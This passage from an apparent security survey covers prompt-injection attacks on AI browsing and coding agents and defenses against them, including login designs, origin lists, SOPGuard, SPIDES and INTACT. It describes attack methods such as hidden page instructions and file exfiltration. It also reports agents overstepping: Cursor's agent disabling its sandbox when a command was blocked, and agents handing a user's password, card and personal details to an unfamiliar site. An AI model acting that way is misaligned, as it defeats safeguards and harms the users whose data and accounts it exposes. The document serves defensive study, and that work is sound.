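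Trail of Bits found that these attacks worked on several agentic browsers, but it gives no success rates. It also does not name the browsers, because the vendors declined coordinated disclosure, so readers cannot tell whether they are still vulnerable.

### Comments that steer an agent

In 2025, Shapira and colleagues reported how often attacks on browsing agents succeeded. They built a travel website called City-Explorer, posted malicious comments on it, and asked four agents to do ordinary tasks such as summarizing a page. Do Browser is an extension in the user's own browser. Browser Use runs in a clean local profile. OpenOperator runs on a remote machine and keeps nothing between tasks. OpenAI's Operator also ran remotely but could keep logins.

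They describe nine kinds of harm and list what each one requires:

| What the attack requires | Harms |
|---|---|
| A live session or stored credentials | Reading private data; taking over credentials; acting as the user |
| Camera or microphone permission | Joining a call with the camera on |
| Access to local files | Sending a file to the attacker |
| Nothing | Ending the task early; looping forever; visiting a site the attacker chose; giving the user a false answer |

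None of the nine requires the cookie's value, and six don't require a session either. Browser Use started without any of the user's logins, but it still opened a system file on her computer and sent the contents to the researchers' server. An agent in a clean profile is safer mostly because its browser holds less to steal.

The three attacks that need a session or credentials can do more personal damage. Do Browser posted a false confession of theft on a test Twitter account. It also revealed and sent out a Facebook password that the browser had filled in. Isolation would have helped here, because an agent cannot leak a password from a field it cannot read. But it would not have helped with another version of the attack, in which the agent uses a logged-in account to start a password reset for the attacker.

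OpenAI's Operator was harder to misuse. It posted an unwanted comment when the user had told it to handle the whole task while she went for coffee. Without such an instruction, it was much more likely to ask first. Operator was also less likely to raise a warning when the malicious text was worded as a recommendation than as a command.

In further experiments, Shapira and colleagues ran Browser Use with several models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and tried each attack 20 times on each model. Success rates ranged from 80% to 100% overall, and from 90% to 100% for attacks that stopped the task or redirected the agent. Attacks that stole files or posted on social media succeeded 80% to 100% of the time. With only 20 trials, an observed rate of 80% is compatible with a true rate of about 58% to 92%. The researchers also reworded some of the harder attacks to suit particular models,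 so the rates partly reflect tuning. The models are now old, and developers have trained later ones to resist such attacks, so these rates are a poor estimate for an agent in late 2026. The list of requirements is likely to stay accurate for longer, because it depends on what the browser exposes to the agent.

Ukani and colleagues cite earlier work by Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik in which prompt injection leaked cookies and user credentials to attackers. Hiding the cookie from the agent would keep it from leaking this way.

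### Agents that give away information unprompted

In a December 2025 study, Ukani and colleagues tested eight agents, mostly without trying to attack them. The agents were ChatGPT Agent, Google's Project Mariner, Browserbase's Director, Comet, Amazon's Nova Act, Browser Use, and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use and Claude in Chrome. The researchers made 15 measurements in five areas, including protection against dangerous sites, tracking between sites and leaks of personal information. They counted a problem only if a user would not have had it in the agent's underlying browser (or in Chrome, for agents built on Chromium).

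The researchers found 30 problems, with at least two in every agent. Seven of these are only that an agent's model runs on someone else's servers, which is true of most AI products, but others are much more serious.

In the most relevant test, researchers gave each agent the details of an invented user named Sarah, including her usual username and password, and asked it to find the cheapest shoes on a test site. One linked page offered a discount to visitors who entered personal information, and a stricter version hid the price until they did. Claude Computer Use and Director entered Sarah's email address, login credentials, race and sexual orientation on both versions, although the site was unfamiliar and she had not told them to share anything. Director also entered her credit card number. Claude Computer Use was going to do the same, but a safety override stopped it. Claude in Chrome shared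 only her age and zip code, and only when the page hid the price.

These agents had Sarah's password because she had mentioned it earlier in the chat. Keeping it out of the model's input would have kept it off the shoe site, whereas hiding her cookies would not have. This finding supports isolation more directly than any other here, and the agents exposed the password without any hidden instructions from an attacker.

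The same study found other weaknesses that expose credentials. Six of the eight agents showed no warning for a test page on Google's list of phishing and malware sites. An agent that fails to detect a fake bank page might ask the user to log in there, and she might do so, assuming the agent had checked the page. The attacker could then use her password to start his own session, regardless of what the agent could see. Browser Use, running a Claude model, clicked through a warning that a site's security certificate was not trustworthy. On Linux, Nova Act and Browser Use had turned off encryption for passwords saved in the browser, which would make them easier to steal from the disk.

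### Browsers inside coding assistants

Coding assistants now contain browsers too, so that the agent can preview a project or read a web page. A normal browser stops web pages from running commands on the computer, stops local files from reading other files, and lets only itself change the address bar. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* reports that Forever Security tested five of these products in 2026 and that one of these protections failed in each.

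In Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop, a single local file could read the rest of the disk. The attack starts with a project that looks like a financial report. When the developer asks the assistant to set it up, the assistant offers a link to a file in the project. The developer clicks it and sees nothing unusual. VS Code and Claude Desktop confined the page to its own folder but did not confine a background script that the page could start. Codex had no folder limit. On Forever's test machine, the script collected login keys for servers and tokens for publishing software, then sent them out.

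The model never needs to read those keys, so keeping secrets out of its input would not have protected them. Storing them in a vault, away from ordinary files, would probably have protected them.

Cursor's flaw involved the agent more directly. A page showed the developer a harmless button and hid a command for the agent behind it. The agent read the command and asked to run it, and the developer could approve with one keypress. When Cursor's sandbox, which limits what commands can do, blocked the command, the agent turned the sandbox off and tried again, though nothing on the page had told it to. The attack does not always work, and in the test it only opened a calculator, but a real attacker could have launched any program with the developer's privileges. Such a program might well read the browser's cookie files itself.

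In GitHub Copilot, a page could choose the address that the app displayed. In a test, *Forever* put GitHub's login address above a fake sign-in form, and the agent's list of tabs showed the false address too. Hiding cookies doesn't protect against this, because the developer types the password herself.

GitHub fixed its flaw on October 13, before Forever had filed a report. Cursor released a fix on October 1, three weeks after Forever's report. Codex and VS Code still had no fix on October 29, and Forever had heard nothing from OpenAI since reporting the Codex flaw in July. Microsoft and Anthropic declined Forever's reports because a developer must first mark the project folder as trusted, but Anthropic accepted a report that another company, Noma Security, filed one day after Forever's.

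Forever's Gal Weizman replies that the tools are unusable without that approval, so everyone gives it. His reply is reasonable, since a developer who trusts a folder may expect its code to run but is unlikely to expect that opening a report will expose every file on her computer.

### What vendors have fixed, and what they say about prompt injection

Vendors have fixed many specific faults. Browser Use restored password encryption before Ukani and colleagues contacted it. The researchers sent vendors 13 reports in October and November 2025, and Perplexity added the missing phishing warnings to Comet by early December. Browserbase dismissed all four reports about Director, including one about a browser 16 major versions out of date, but had updated that browser by mid-November. Amazon paid a bounty, added a warning to its documentation and was still investigating. Google assigned its second-highest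 priority to the issue reported to it. Anthropic asked for more information on three reports, Browser Use did not answer two, and OpenAI dismissed one.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes a flaw in Claude in Chrome called ShadowPrompt. An attacker could exploit it from an invisible frame, without the user clicking anything or seeing a permission prompt. The extension trusted every subdomain of claude.ai, and one of them hosted a faulty component for telling people from bots. Anthropic fixed this in version 1.0.41. It released its first fix for another flaw, ClaudeBleed, in version 1.0.70, but researchers got around it within a day. The Alliance now lists both flaws as closed.

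In June 2026, the security company LayerX got agents to ignore their safeguards by presenting a harmful request as part of a game. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) lists Atlas and Comet among the affected products. *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* (Horne, 2026) reports that all six tools LayerX tested leaked data and that most vendors had not fixed the problem by the end of the month.

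In August, Zenity Labs showed attacks on Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Comet, Atlas and Edge at the Black Hat security conference. CTech reports that the attacks could steal information, take over accounts and gain control of a user's device without a click. In September, *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) described attacks on agents in five products. These attacks came from other browser extensions instead of web pages. Isolation would stop a hijacked agent from leaking hidden passwords or cookies in these attacks, but it would not prevent the other damage.

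Vendors do not claim to have solved prompt injection. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite OpenAI's December 2025 acknowledgment that prompt injection will remain a problem and that perfect protection within the model is impossible. When users let Claude in Chrome act without asking, Anthropic shows a warning that begins "HIGH RISK" and says their data could be in danger. Browser Use told Shapira and colleagues that protection needs several layers, such as lists of approved sites and accounts with limited privileges.

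AI browsers increasingly include defenses that do not rely only on the model's judgment. Wiz's *Agentic Browser Security*, a review of the field at the start of 2026, lists several. Claude in Chrome asked for confirmation before publishing or sharing data and blocked high-risk categories such as banking sites. Brave ran its agent in a separate browser profile. Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out, from earlier research on security warnings, that people get used to approving confirmation prompts, which makes the prompts less effective. Blocking a site does not depend on the user's attention, but it also prevents the agent from helping the user there.

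The Cloud Security Alliance argues that patches fix individual bugs but leave the agent with the access that made those bugs worth exploiting. It advises people to assume that an attacker will eventually take control of the agent, and to work out beforehand the worst the agent could do.

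## Logging an agent in without showing it the secret

An attacker who takes control of a browsing agent can use any session the agent is in. How the agent logged in largely determines whether the attacker also gets a password or cookie that works elsewhere. Developers can log an agent in several ways without including the secret in the model's input. Some software still has to handle the secret, and the designs differ mainly in which software does this and how much the user has to trust it.

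### The person types the password

In a handover, the agent stops at the login page, the user logs in, and the agent then continues. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, launched in July 2025, for example, ran in a remote browser and asked the user to take control of that browser to fill in the site's own login form.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) said the company would not collect or store what users typed after taking control from the agent, because the model did not need it. The product's help page, *ChatGPT agent*, adds that the software took no screenshots while the user was in control.

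Recording resumed when she gave control back. OpenAI kept the screenshots from the rest of the task until she deleted the chat, and then removed them within 90 days. Authorized staff and contractors could view them for purposes such as investigating abuse. A handover therefore protected what she typed, but not what the site displayed once she returned control. If she returned control with a page of recovery codes open, the next screenshot would have exposed the codes to the model.

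The cookies also stayed on the remote machine for as long as each site allowed, so the agent could start a later task already logged in. A user who didn't want this could delete all browsing data and log out of every site with one click.

OpenAI has since replaced ChatGPT agent with ChatGPT Work, whose cloud browser collects the password in a separate form. Before the form appears, a second model checks the login request and the destination for signs of phishing. The user can also inspect the web address, a preview of the form and the live page. OpenAI says it does not store the username and password. The user can still take over the whole browser when the agent gets stuck, but OpenAI's instructions for the cloud browser leave out its earlier promise about screenshots during a takeover, so the form is the safer place to enter a password.

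The password still passes through a computer that OpenAI runs, so the user has to trust OpenAI's software to discard it. Once the password is discarded, the valuable secret on the machine is the session cookie. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, also argues that the password is not the main problem. It reports that until shortly before, OpenAI's documentation had ruled out logging in through the cloud browser.

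A user can sign out of a site in the cloud browser by clearing that site's data. But if someone has already copied the cookie, she also needs to end the session on the site itself.

Microsoft's agent, Cowork, works in a tab of the user's own Edge browser instead of on a remote machine. Microsoft says that credentials, cookies and session tokens stay on the user's device. When a login is needed, Cowork switches the user to the browser. It asks for smaller items, such as an address or a confirmation code, in the chat, so a code typed there would enter the model's input.

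The main drawback of a handover is that the person has to be available. If the agent reaches a login page while she is asleep, the task waits until morning. She also has to notice if the agent has brought her to a fake site. OpenAI's phishing check helps with this, but it relies on another model's judgment.

### A password manager fills the form

Wang (2025), in *Closing the credential risk gap for AI agents using a browser*, describes people pasting their passwords into the agent's app so that it won't stop midway and wait. Wang was announcing 1Password's alternative, in which the password manager fills in the login form after a person approves.

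A later version, 1Password for Claude, runs on the user's own Mac. 1Password sets out how it works:

1. **Pairing.** The 1Password app uses the operating system's code-signing checks to confirm that Anthropic published the Claude app. The user then approves the connection, normally only once.
2. **Request.** The agent names the site it wants to log in to and may give a short reason. 1Password treats this as an unverified claim and uses it only to find matching entries.
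3. **Approval.** The 1Password app shows the user the request. She can accept the suggested entry, choose another or refuse.
4. **Filling.** The app sends the approved entry over an encrypted channel to 1Password's browser extension, which fills in and submits the form.
5. **Status.** The agent learns whether the login succeeded. It can also see the entry's title, username and saved web addresses, but not the password or the one-time code.

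Each approval covers only one agent session. The extension keeps the entry encrypted in memory until the agent finishes, the browser closes or nine hours pass. It fills in the password only on sites saved with the entry. If the agent opens a convincing copy of the coffee-filter shop's site, the extension does not fill anything in because the address does not match, whereas a person typing the password might be fooled.

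Encryption does not protect the password during the fill itself, because the extension has to put the real password into the page. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Claude in Chrome could read a password displayed as dots. 1Password deals with this by having the agent "sleep", meaning that it stops reading the page until 1Password reports a result. Meanwhile, the extension enters the password, submits the form and checks that the submission went through. If it failed, the extension clears the fields before the agent resumes reading the page.

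This works only if Claude's software stops reading. 1Password can verify that it is connected to the genuine Claude app, but it depends on that app to behave properly afterwards. 1Password accepts the risk that a compromised app could make its own requests for credentials, though the user would still have to approve each one.

Scripts are another possible weakness. 1Password acknowledges that any script running on the page can access the submitted values. Normally such a script belongs to the site, which receives the password anyway. But Claude in Chrome could run its own scripts in early 2026, so a misled agent might inject one before the fill, and it would keep running while the agent was paused. None of the work discussed here demonstrates this attack against 1Password, and Anthropic's safeguards might well block it. The possibility is still a reason to restrict script injection even when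 a password manager handles the login.

1Password also removes its buttons and suggestions from any tab that the agent controls. Otherwise the agent could click a suggestion and fill in an entry without asking. The same problem arises when an agent uses a browser with an ordinary password manager, and an agent that can read password fields could then read the password it had filled in.

Where the browser runs also affects which computers handle the password. 1Password's original service filled in passwords using a copy of its extension installed in remote browsers run by Browserbase. The encrypted channel protected the password in transit, but the extension had to decrypt it on the remote machine. In the Claude version, the password never passes through the agent provider's computers.

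agent-browser, a command-line tool for controlling browsers, offers a simpler version of this. According to its *Security* page, the developer stores a password under a name, and the agent asks the tool to log in with that name. The tool normally opens the stored login address itself. If the developer tells it to use a page already open, it compares the page's origin with the stored address before filling in each field. It also stops without submitting if the page replaces the password field at the last moment.

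This hides the password from the model, but the agent may still be able to get it with other tools. Unless the developer supplies an encryption key, agent-browser creates one and saves it next to the encrypted passwords, in a file that other users of the computer can't open. A coding agent usually runs under the developer's user account, so if it can open arbitrary files, it could read both the key and the passwords. Unless the developer blocks them, agent-browser also has commands for running scripts and saving the browser's state, so an agent that never saw the password might still save a logged-in session to a file.

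1Password's guarantees no longer apply after the login. The company says the agent product's own safeguards then control what the agent does inside the account.

### A vault adds the secret to the request

A vault adds the credential after the request has left the agent's reach, so the page never contains it. On September 27, 2026, Kenney and colleagues tested their employer's product, Corvic Security Vault, with sandboxed code.

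The agent's code receives a list of connectors, each with a name and a fixed web address for one outside service. The code picks a connector by name, and software outside the sandbox adds the credential to requests for that address. Kenney and colleagues ran two experiments, one with a GitHub connector and one with a connector for the economic data service FRED, and sorted their 16 checks into seven areas.

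Several checks covered places where a misled agent might look for secrets. Developers often keep keys in environment variables, which are settings that programs can read. The sandbox had 20 of these, and none contained a recognizable credential. None of 12 common locations for credential files existed. Requests for the cloud machine's own credentials got no answer. With the GitHub connector attached, a request to OpenAI's API failed for lack of a login, so the vault had not sent GitHub's credential there. The successful GitHub request was also an important check, because a sandbox with no internet connection would pass most of the others.

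Passing all 16 checks is limited evidence. Kenney and colleagues chose the checks deliberately, and they warn against reading the result as a pass rate. Because the checks were not a random sample of everything that could go wrong, the result sets no statistical limit on the failure rate. Even with a random sample, zero failures in 16 checks would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 17%, at 95% confidence. They did not test redirects to other addresses, the capture of refresh tokens or a service that an attacker had taken over. They also did not verify how the vault encrypts stored secrets or keeps customers' data apart. An attacker who could not find the key in the sandbox would probably try some of these next.

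Vaults also put many secrets in one place. Kenney and colleagues cite a June 2024 incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and applications. Hugging Face detected unauthorized access to secrets that customers had stored for their applications and advised affected users to replace them. But a company can find and cancel credentials much more easily when they are in a vault than when employees have pasted them into hundreds of chats.

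In ordinary browsing, the browser's cookie store already offers much of this protection. A vault is safer because the agent's tools cannot list its contents, whereas a debugging interface can list cookies. However, few consumer sites accept access keys for personal accounts, so for now vaults are mainly useful to developers and businesses.

### A browser with fewer sessions in it

The user can also give the agent a browser that contains fewer secrets. The most restrictive version is a logged-out mode. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas* describes one in the now discontinued browser, in which the agent used none of the existing cookies and was not logged in to any accounts. A misled agent in this mode has no account to misuse, although it can still leak whatever the user has told it. The agent also can't do tasks that require an account, such as looking up which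 coffee filters the user bought in March, though it could still compare prices for them.

In August 2026, Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for longer office tasks, gained its own browser inside the Claude desktop app. Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* describes it as "Claude's browser, not yours". The browser starts with none of the user's logins. The user can log in to sites there one by one, or import cookies from her usual browser and choose which sites to include.

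Importing a cookie copies a bearer credential from one browser to another, which lets the second browser skip the login page and any code from the user's phone. A cookie thief does the same thing without the user's permission.

The choice of sites to import therefore matters, and Anthropic has changed the default. In late August, Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork* stated that banking, email and single sign-on sites were not preselected. By November, every site was preselected, and users had to deselect the ones they did not want. Anthropic now labels banking, email and sign-in provider sites and lists them first.

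A user who accepted the import's default selection in August would have left out her email and bank, but the later default would include them. Labels help people who read the list, but people in a hurry often accept the default. Email needs particular care because password resets are sent there, and a session with a sign-in provider may let the agent into any site that accepts that provider's login. Anthropic strongly advises against using the browser for sensitive information such as financial accounts, and it blocks sites that it considers high-risk. Leaving banks and email unselected by default would fit that advice better.

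Anthropic also writes that Claude does not "see" saved logins unless the user imports them. "See" seems to mean "use" here, so it is unclear whether the model could read an imported cookie's value. The built-in browser has the same browsing capabilities as Claude in Chrome. If those still include running scripts, the agent could probably read imported cookies that lack `HttpOnly`, along with any tokens in local storage.

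Imported logins remain available to later Cowork tasks on the same computer. Cookie import is on by default for organizations, except those that have enabled Anthropic's settings for health data. An owner can turn it off, but Anthropic says that cookies already imported remain until the user clears them or they expire. An administrator who turns off import after an incident therefore also has to make sure that employees clear their existing cookies. The browser's safety checks can also examine the latest screenshot, and Anthropic may keep a copy in its records, so an image of an account page can leave the computer even if the cookie stays there.

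Some other products separate sessions less. *Where Does an Agent's Browser Live* (2026), a survey of nine products, reports that all agents on a Grok Bot account share one cloud computer and its logins. Devin, a coding agent, lets a team save a logged-in browser state that later sessions inherit. Browser Use's cloud service can receive a whole Chrome profile, including saved passwords. In these products, a login that one person made for one task may be available to other agents or to colleagues long afterwards.

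### Sessions tied to a device

The designs so far control who can reach a secret. Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC), developed mainly by Google, makes a stolen cookie much less useful. Google designed it when attackers had few browsing agents to target, as a defense against malware that copies cookies from people's computers. Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026) argue in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* that software alone cannot reliably prevent such copying, because malware can read the same files and memory as the browser.

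DBSC uses a pair of cryptographic keys. The private key produces signatures, and anyone with the public key can check them but not forge them. When the person logs in, the site asks her browser to start a bound session. The browser creates the key pair in the computer's security hardware, which stores the private key and doesn't let any program copy it. According to Report URI, a web security service that has adopted DBSC, the browser then sends the site the public key, signed to prove that the browser holds the private key.

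The site now issues a short-lived cookie. When the cookie expires, the browser uses the private key to prove that it is on the same device, and the site sends a new one, all without the person noticing.

Suppose the shop's cookies last ten minutes. A thief who copies one to his own computer can use it for at most ten minutes, which is still long enough to place an order. When it expires, the site does not renew it because his browser can't produce the signature.

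The same would apply if an agent leaked the cookie through a log or a prompt injection. However, DBSC does not restrict the agent itself, because the agent works in the browser that can use the key. Chromium's *Intent to Ship* (2026), the proposal to release DBSC in Chrome, describes the aim as forcing malware to act on the victim's own device, where it is easier to detect, but a misled agent already acts on that device.

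DBSC may also conflict with session import. A bound cookie copied from Chrome into Claude's browser would probably stop working when it expired, since Claude's browser would have no access to Chrome's key. Anthropic does not offer import from Chrome on Windows, where DBSC is most widely available. It gives no reason, but Chrome's encryption of stored cookies is a likelier explanation than DBSC. With a cloud browser, any bound cookie would be tied to the provider's machine instead of the person's laptop.

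W3C has published *Device Bound Session Credentials* (DBSC) for comment as a First Public Working Draft but has not yet recommended it as a standard. W3C's technical reviewers preferred a different design. According to one participant's summary in the Chromium discussion, the reviewers expected sites to find Google's version easier to adopt but harder to adapt to future needs. In February 2026, the developers of the Firefox and Safari browser engines had not taken a public position, and in August, Report URI noted that only Chrome had released DBSC.

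Even in Chrome, coverage is uneven. Helme's *Device Bound Session Credentials lands in Chrome on macOS* describes a gradual rollout that began with version 145 on Windows and version 147 on macOS. Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) announced in May that DBSC was on by default for business customers using Chrome on Windows. Helme, who helped introduce DBSC at Report URI, found that his own Mac was in a comparison group for which Google had switched off the key service. Chrome gave no warning, and his session continued with ordinary cookies.

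Google's developer guide, *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)*, explains that Chrome may fall back to a long-lived cookie in some cases if the site still keeps one. This fallback makes DBSC easy for sites to adopt, but the cookie could be worth stealing, which leaves some users with less protection than they might assume. Helme, in *Everything I learned shipping Device Bound Session Credentials*, also reports two faults that turned bound sessions back into ordinary ones while everything seemed to work. Ackerman and colleagues report that sessions protected by DBSC are stolen significantly less often, but give no figures.

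### How the designs compare

The table describes each design separately, but they can be combined. For example, a person might use a separate browser, let a password manager fill in the one login she needs, and benefit from device binding if the site supports it.

| Design | Secret visible to the model | Secret held by the provider | Harm possible if the agent is misled | Effort for the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
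| Handover in a cloud browser | Not the password, unless the site displays it; the cookie only if a tool exposes it | The session cookie; the password passes through | Anything the session permits, including in later tasks | Enters the password, and any code, at each login |
| 1Password for Claude | Not the password, if the agent stops reading during the fill | No password; the session stays in the local browser | Anything the session permits | Pairs the apps once, then approves each request |
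| Vault | Not in the 16 checks by Kenney and colleagues | The credential, for as long as the connector exists | Anything the credential permits | Sets up a connector for each service |
| Logged-out browser | No session to expose | No session | False answers and leaks from the chat; theft of local files if the agent can open them | None, but the agent can't use accounts |
| Separate browser with imported sessions (Claude Cowork) | Possibly, if the agent can run scripts | Cookies stay on the person's computer; the provider may keep screenshots | Anything the imported sessions permit | Checks the list of sites before importing |
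| Device-bound session | Possibly, but a copied cookie soon expires | Depends on where the browser runs | Anything the session permits, through the agent's own browser | None, where the site and browser support it |

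## Limiting what a logged-in agent can do

Most of the login designs above let a misled agent do anything the session permits. Reducing the harm such an agent can do means limiting its actions, regardless of which secrets it can read. Google has described its limits for Chrome in some detail.

### Chrome's site lists and reviewing model

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a design that keeps two lists of origins for each task. The agent may read pages from read-only origins, and may also click and type on read-writable ones.

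Suppose a person asks the agent to look up coffee filters on a product-testing site and then order them from a shop. The testing site belongs on the read-only list and the shop on the read-writable list. The planning model proposes both sites, and a separate gating function decides whether they are relevant to the task. The gating function receives no untrusted web content, so a review containing malicious instructions cannot influence it directly. The person's email is on neither list. If a review causes the planning model to try to open their inbox, the gating function still has to approve the visit and should reject it as irrelevant.

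The design also withholds frames from unlisted origins, so an advertisement in such a frame never reaches the model. The agent can send information it has read only to read-writable sites. A web address can also carry information out, and Trail of Bits leaked a user's name this way in one attack. Chrome therefore allows the model to generate only known, public addresses.

The lists don't help when the hostile text and the harmful button are on the same site. For this case, Chrome has another Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic, which checks each proposed action against the user's goal. The critic receives only metadata about the action, so text on the page can't reach it directly. If it rejects an action, the planning model gets feedback and tries another plan. After repeated failures, the agent can return control to the user.

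Withholding the page from the critic protects it but also limits what it can judge. A proposed change of delivery address during a reorder would look suspicious from metadata alone, but a proposed change of seller might not, even if the agent chose the new seller only because of a fake review. Actions are even harder to judge when the request is vague. Hossen asked an agent to complete any pending setup tasks in a guide, and an injected note supplied the address that would receive the account's billing events. Registering an address was the kind of task the user had requested, so a critic given only the goal and the action might well have approved it.

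Chrome also has to identify correctly who supplied each part of a page. *What It Is, Not What It Says* notes that a script from another company can write text directly into the shop's page, and the browser treats that text as the shop's own. Chrome's check on frames would miss such text. On 1,270 real webpages, browsers' standard method attributed 58.7% of third-party elements to the site itself.

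According to Parker, Google's first version left out part of the design and tracked only the read-writable list. That may be why Roesner and Kohlbrenner found in early 2026 that Chrome with Gemini could read frames from other sites. Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, repeats that Chrome limits the agent to relevant origins but does not mention separate lists for reading and acting. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* reports that Chrome performed best of the five products in Zenity Labs' August tests, although the researchers still got its agent to delete a user's Amazon Web Services servers.

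### The Trail of Bits rule, tried on two shops

Chrome relies partly on models to decide which sites and actions suit a task. Trail of Bits proposes a rule that needs no such judgment. The browser keeps a list of every origin whose content has entered the chat, and the length of the list determines what the agent may do:

- With no origins listed, the agent may make requests freely.
- With one, it may make requests only to that origin.
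- With several, it may make no requests at all, because nobody can tell which origin influenced the model's output.

Suppose the person wants the agent to order the filters from whichever of two shops sells them for less. The chat starts with no origins, so the agent can open the first shop, where the filters cost $12. The list now has one entry, so the agent can fill a basket at that shop but can't open the other one.

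Starting with a web search does not help. Trail of Bits would treat search results as coming from several origins, so an agent that searched first could not open any of the results. If the person attaches pages from both shops herself, the agent can compare the prices but can't order from either.

The task is still possible with two chats. She gets the $12 price from one, then starts another at the second shop and tells the agent to order if the filters cost less than $12. If they cost more, she goes back to the first chat. Ten shops would take ten chats, and she would have to copy the prices between them, which is most of the work she wanted the agent to do. A purchase from a single shop could also fail partway, because two host names count as different origins even when one company owns both. If the shop's checkout is on another host name, the agent would have to stop between the basket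 and the payment.

In return, the rule would block most theft of one site's data by another without depending on a model, but it would not block the Instagram attack, which can stay within one site. Trail of Bits acknowledges that the idea needs more research. Chrome's lists are more useful for the price comparison because both shops can be writable, but they rely on the critic to catch a hostile review at one shop that affects what the agent does at the other.

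### Following information between sites

The rule's drawback is that it treats everything in the chat as a possible influence on every request. Another approach is to record where each piece of information came from and intervene only when the agent is about to put it somewhere else. Wang and colleagues built such a system, SOPGuard, and a benchmark, SOPBench, to measure the problem.

SOPBench pairs ten kinds of pages with private data, such as bank and email pages, with five places where an agent might write: X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms. In the main test, the agent handles private information on one page and then meets an injected instruction to reveal it on another. The researchers counted a leak only if the agent wrote the exact data the attacker wanted. Their results for Atlas add up to 99 leaks in 150 runs, or 66%, but each pairing was run only three times.

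The attack's success depended heavily on the page and on the attacker's effort. BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, leaked personnel data to Reddit in only 3% of runs when it used GPT-5.4 and the attack text was handwritten. With Google Forms, the rate was 100% for most kinds of data. An automated process that kept revising the attack text raised the Reddit rate from 3% to 49%. A low success rate for one fixed attack is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe.

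Without an attacker, whether BrowserOS leaked data depended on the page's layout. When a page contained another site's page in a frame, and the user asked BrowserOS to put a summary of everything in a text box, it copied the framed data every time. It leaked nothing when it visited the two pages one after the other with no injected text.

SOPGuard attaches an origin label to everything the agent reads. If the agent reads three monthly totals on a bank's page and works out the average, the average also gets the bank's label. Before the agent types text into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with the page's origin. If any label differs, SOPGuard pauses and shows a pop-up listing the sites, and the user decides whether to continue. In the price comparison, the agent could read both shops' prices and order from the cheaper one. The user would see the pop-up only if the agent tried to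 type information from one shop into the other.

SOPGuard reduced BrowserOS's violation rate on the benchmark to zero, and the agent still completed about as many tasks as before. With GPT-5.4, for example, its score on Mind2Web, a general test of web tasks, went from 32.8% to 32.4%. None of the differences across four benchmarks was statistically significant, though five runs per setting can't rule out a small loss. Average running time rose by 2.07% to 5.79%, depending on the benchmark and model.

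Wang and colleagues do not count a transfer that the user approves as a violation, so the zero means that SOPGuard interrupted every leak, but the user still has to refuse each one. The labels also depend on the agent's own model, which decides what earlier information went into a new piece of text. With GPT-5.4 and o3, those decisions scored at least 0.955 out of 1 for overlap with human annotators' labels, even with data from ten sites. But a page that can mislead the model about its task might also mislead it about where its information came from. The researchers tested attacks adapted to SOPGuard, but no set of tests can rule this out while a model assigns the labels.

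They also tried five programs that look for injected text, and none had both few misses and few false alarms. WebSentinel missed at most 1% of hostile pages but flagged 6% to 44% of clean ones, depending on the site. Chrome runs a detector of this general type on every page the agent reads. These results support Parker's view of the detector as one layer of defense among several.

### Labels inside the page

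Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SPIDES*, object to basing restrictions on the boundary between sites. An agent can leak a person's account details by posting them in a public comment on the same site, and many useful tasks require moving information between sites.

Their system, also called SPIDES, relies on labels attached to individual parts of a page. The user lists the sites she trusts, and the operators of those sites add the labels. One label shows whether the operator vouches for the text, and the other lists who may read it. On the shop's page, the operator would vouch for the product's name and price but not for a customer's review. The operator would also mark her saved card as readable only by her and the shop.

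The agent starts with the trusted, public text and receives placeholders for the rest. To get a summary of the review, it can pass the placeholder to another model that has no tools, and the summary comes back as a new placeholder. It can also ask to read the review directly, but after that, any click on a trusted site needs the user's approval, because the review may have influenced the click. The agent can send private data only to sites on that data's list unless the user approves an exception. SPIDES blocks tools that run arbitrary code, because nobody can determine their effects beforehand.

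If both shops in the price comparison are on her trusted list and vouch for their prices, the agent can read both prices and place the order without asking her. If the choice depends on reading the reviews, she has to approve the order.

To test SPIDES, the researchers built 28 linked websites with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. They assumed that whenever a model read hostile text, the attacker could choose its reply. Across five models, no attack succeeded against SPIDES, while 53.2% to 73.2% succeeded against SOPGuard, because it doesn't check for leaks within a site or for harmful actions that move no data. Since the tests assumed the attacker controlled the model's replies, these rates don't estimate how often an attack would work in practice.

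Across five models, SPIDES completed 67.1% to 86.1% of the ordinary tasks. It completed the most with two of the models, while either SOPGuard or an agent with no defense completed more with the other three. With Claude Opus 5.5, hiding passwords and phishing messages from the main model helped by avoiding some refusals from the provider's safety filters.

The zero attack rate follows from the design, provided that the labels are correct and the user judges every request correctly. The researchers labeled their own sites for the experiment, but on the real web, operators would have to write the labels and keep them up to date. Zverev and colleagues compare this to the accessibility information that many sites already provide. *What It Is, Not What It Says* gives two reasons for doubt: sites adopt even established security measures slowly, and they can't label everything that other companies'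 scripts insert. It also cites a test of a related defense in which one mislabeled element raised the attack success rate from zero to 6%.

Its own system, INTACT, does not need operators' labels. It records which script created each element and gives the model one element at a time, so the text of an advertisement can't influence the decision about the "buy" button. On 1,091 real pages with injected attacks, 12.8% of attacks got past INTACT's planning stage, compared with 73.1% for an ordinary planner. Those that did get past INTACT's could only trigger a request for the user's consent. Splitting up the page disrupted 3.7% of tasks, which seems a reasonable tradeoff, although the tests covered only single pages, not attacks that span several.

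### A narrower permission in place of the session

All of these systems restrict an agent that has the whole session. Delegated authorization, usually through OAuth, gives the agent less access from the start. If the shop supported this, the agent's provider would send the person to a consent page on the shop's own site. The page would list the requested scopes, which are named permissions such as "read past orders". Once she approved, the shop would issue an access token for those scopes.

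| | Lending the session | OAuth grant |
|---|---|---|
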